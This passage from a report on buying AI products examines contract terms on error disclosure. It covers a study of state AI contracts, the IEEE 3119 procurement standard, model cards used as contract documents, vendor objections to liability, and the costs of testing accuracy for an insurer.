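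Public bodies also sign AI contracts that contain little about errors. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate and found that 5.3% dealt with transparency. Those shares are a crude measure, since one good clause can matter more than 20 vague ones, but some of these contracts last a decade or more, so an omission can go uncorrected for years.

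Kim and Kesari recommend standard clauses, stricter review for riskier systems, and vendor fact sheets as a condition of winning and renewing a contract. Their advice supports most of the demands above, including treating a drafting aid differently from a claims decision. An agency would also have to reject fact sheets without error figures, because vendors often left performance results out of the GovAI form.

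The engineering association IEEE published a standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119, in 2025. It is mainly for public bodies and covers everything from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Buyers who follow it evaluate the product as well as the vendor, which fits with the demand for a trial. But it standardizes the buying process, so an insurer that follows it still has to decide which error rates it can tolerate.

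*The Model Card Your Procurement Team Treated Like a Datasheet*, a blog post on tianpan.co, argues against the common practice of attaching a model card to a contract. Researchers write the card to describe how a model behaved, but a customer's lawyers read each sentence as a promise. "Intended use: general question answering" can then become a commitment about the service's scope. A benchmark score of 92% from March may still be in the contract in December, after the vendor has retrained the model twice. The post advises vendors to keep the card on their developer pages and give buyers a separate document, written with lawyers, that defines each commitment's scope and the process for putting things right.

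The argument for two documents is convincing, and Annex A in the first sample clause is a document of this kind. But the lawyers' version may leave out the product's weaknesses. The post's list of contents for the buyer's document includes data storage, security certificates, retirement notice and indemnities, but no known failure conditions. An insurer that received only that document would not learn that the product misreads handwriting. The insurer should therefore read the card as well, and ask about any limitation missing from the annex.

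### What vendors object to

The most serious objection vendors may raise is that liability will make them disclose less. A general warranty of accuracy could well have that effect, because a vendor that pays for every inaccurate sentence will write fewer sentences. The first sample clause tries to avoid this by making it more expensive to omit a known problem than to disclose it. A vendor that lists handwriting as a failure condition with an 11% error rate owes nothing when handwritten invoices go wrong at about that rate, but one that knew about the problem and left it out may have to refund a year's fees.

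Sellers of companies have long worked this way. They give the buyer warranties about the business and disclose the exceptions, and the buyer usually can't bring a claim later over a properly disclosed problem. The seller's lawyers therefore have a reason to make the list of exceptions long. An AI vendor's lawyers may go too far and list every conceivable input, so the insurer should insist on a count or "not measured" beside each entry. A vendor could also protect itself by testing less, because it can't omit a failure condition it never discovered. The insurer has another reason to want a trial because the clause doesn't prevent this.

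The developers' objection that a general model has too many uses to profile is weaker in a contract negotiation. A company that sells a claims assistant knows what the product is for, and an insurer that buys a general model directly can name its five or six main tasks and ask about those. OpenAI already writes separate terms for some uses. It tells ChatGPT for Healthcare customers not to analyse medical images or heart traces, and not to rely mainly on the output when making decisions about a patient. Since OpenAI can set limits this specific, it can probably also supply a few error rates for common office tasks.

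The objection about cost is stronger for some subjects and vendors than for others. Grading 400 household claims takes about 67 hours, which costs a vendor roughly €4,000 at €60 an hour. Four rounds a year cost €16,000, or €800 per customer for a vendor with 20 customers. A start-up with two customers would spend €8,000 on each, and doctors who can judge medical summaries charge far more than €60 an hour.

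An insurer that wants a start-up's product can reduce the cost of testing by grading the results itself and giving the vendor the totals. This gives the vendor its first real error profile and the insurer figures from its own claims. The insurer should withhold some of its test files to test the next version.
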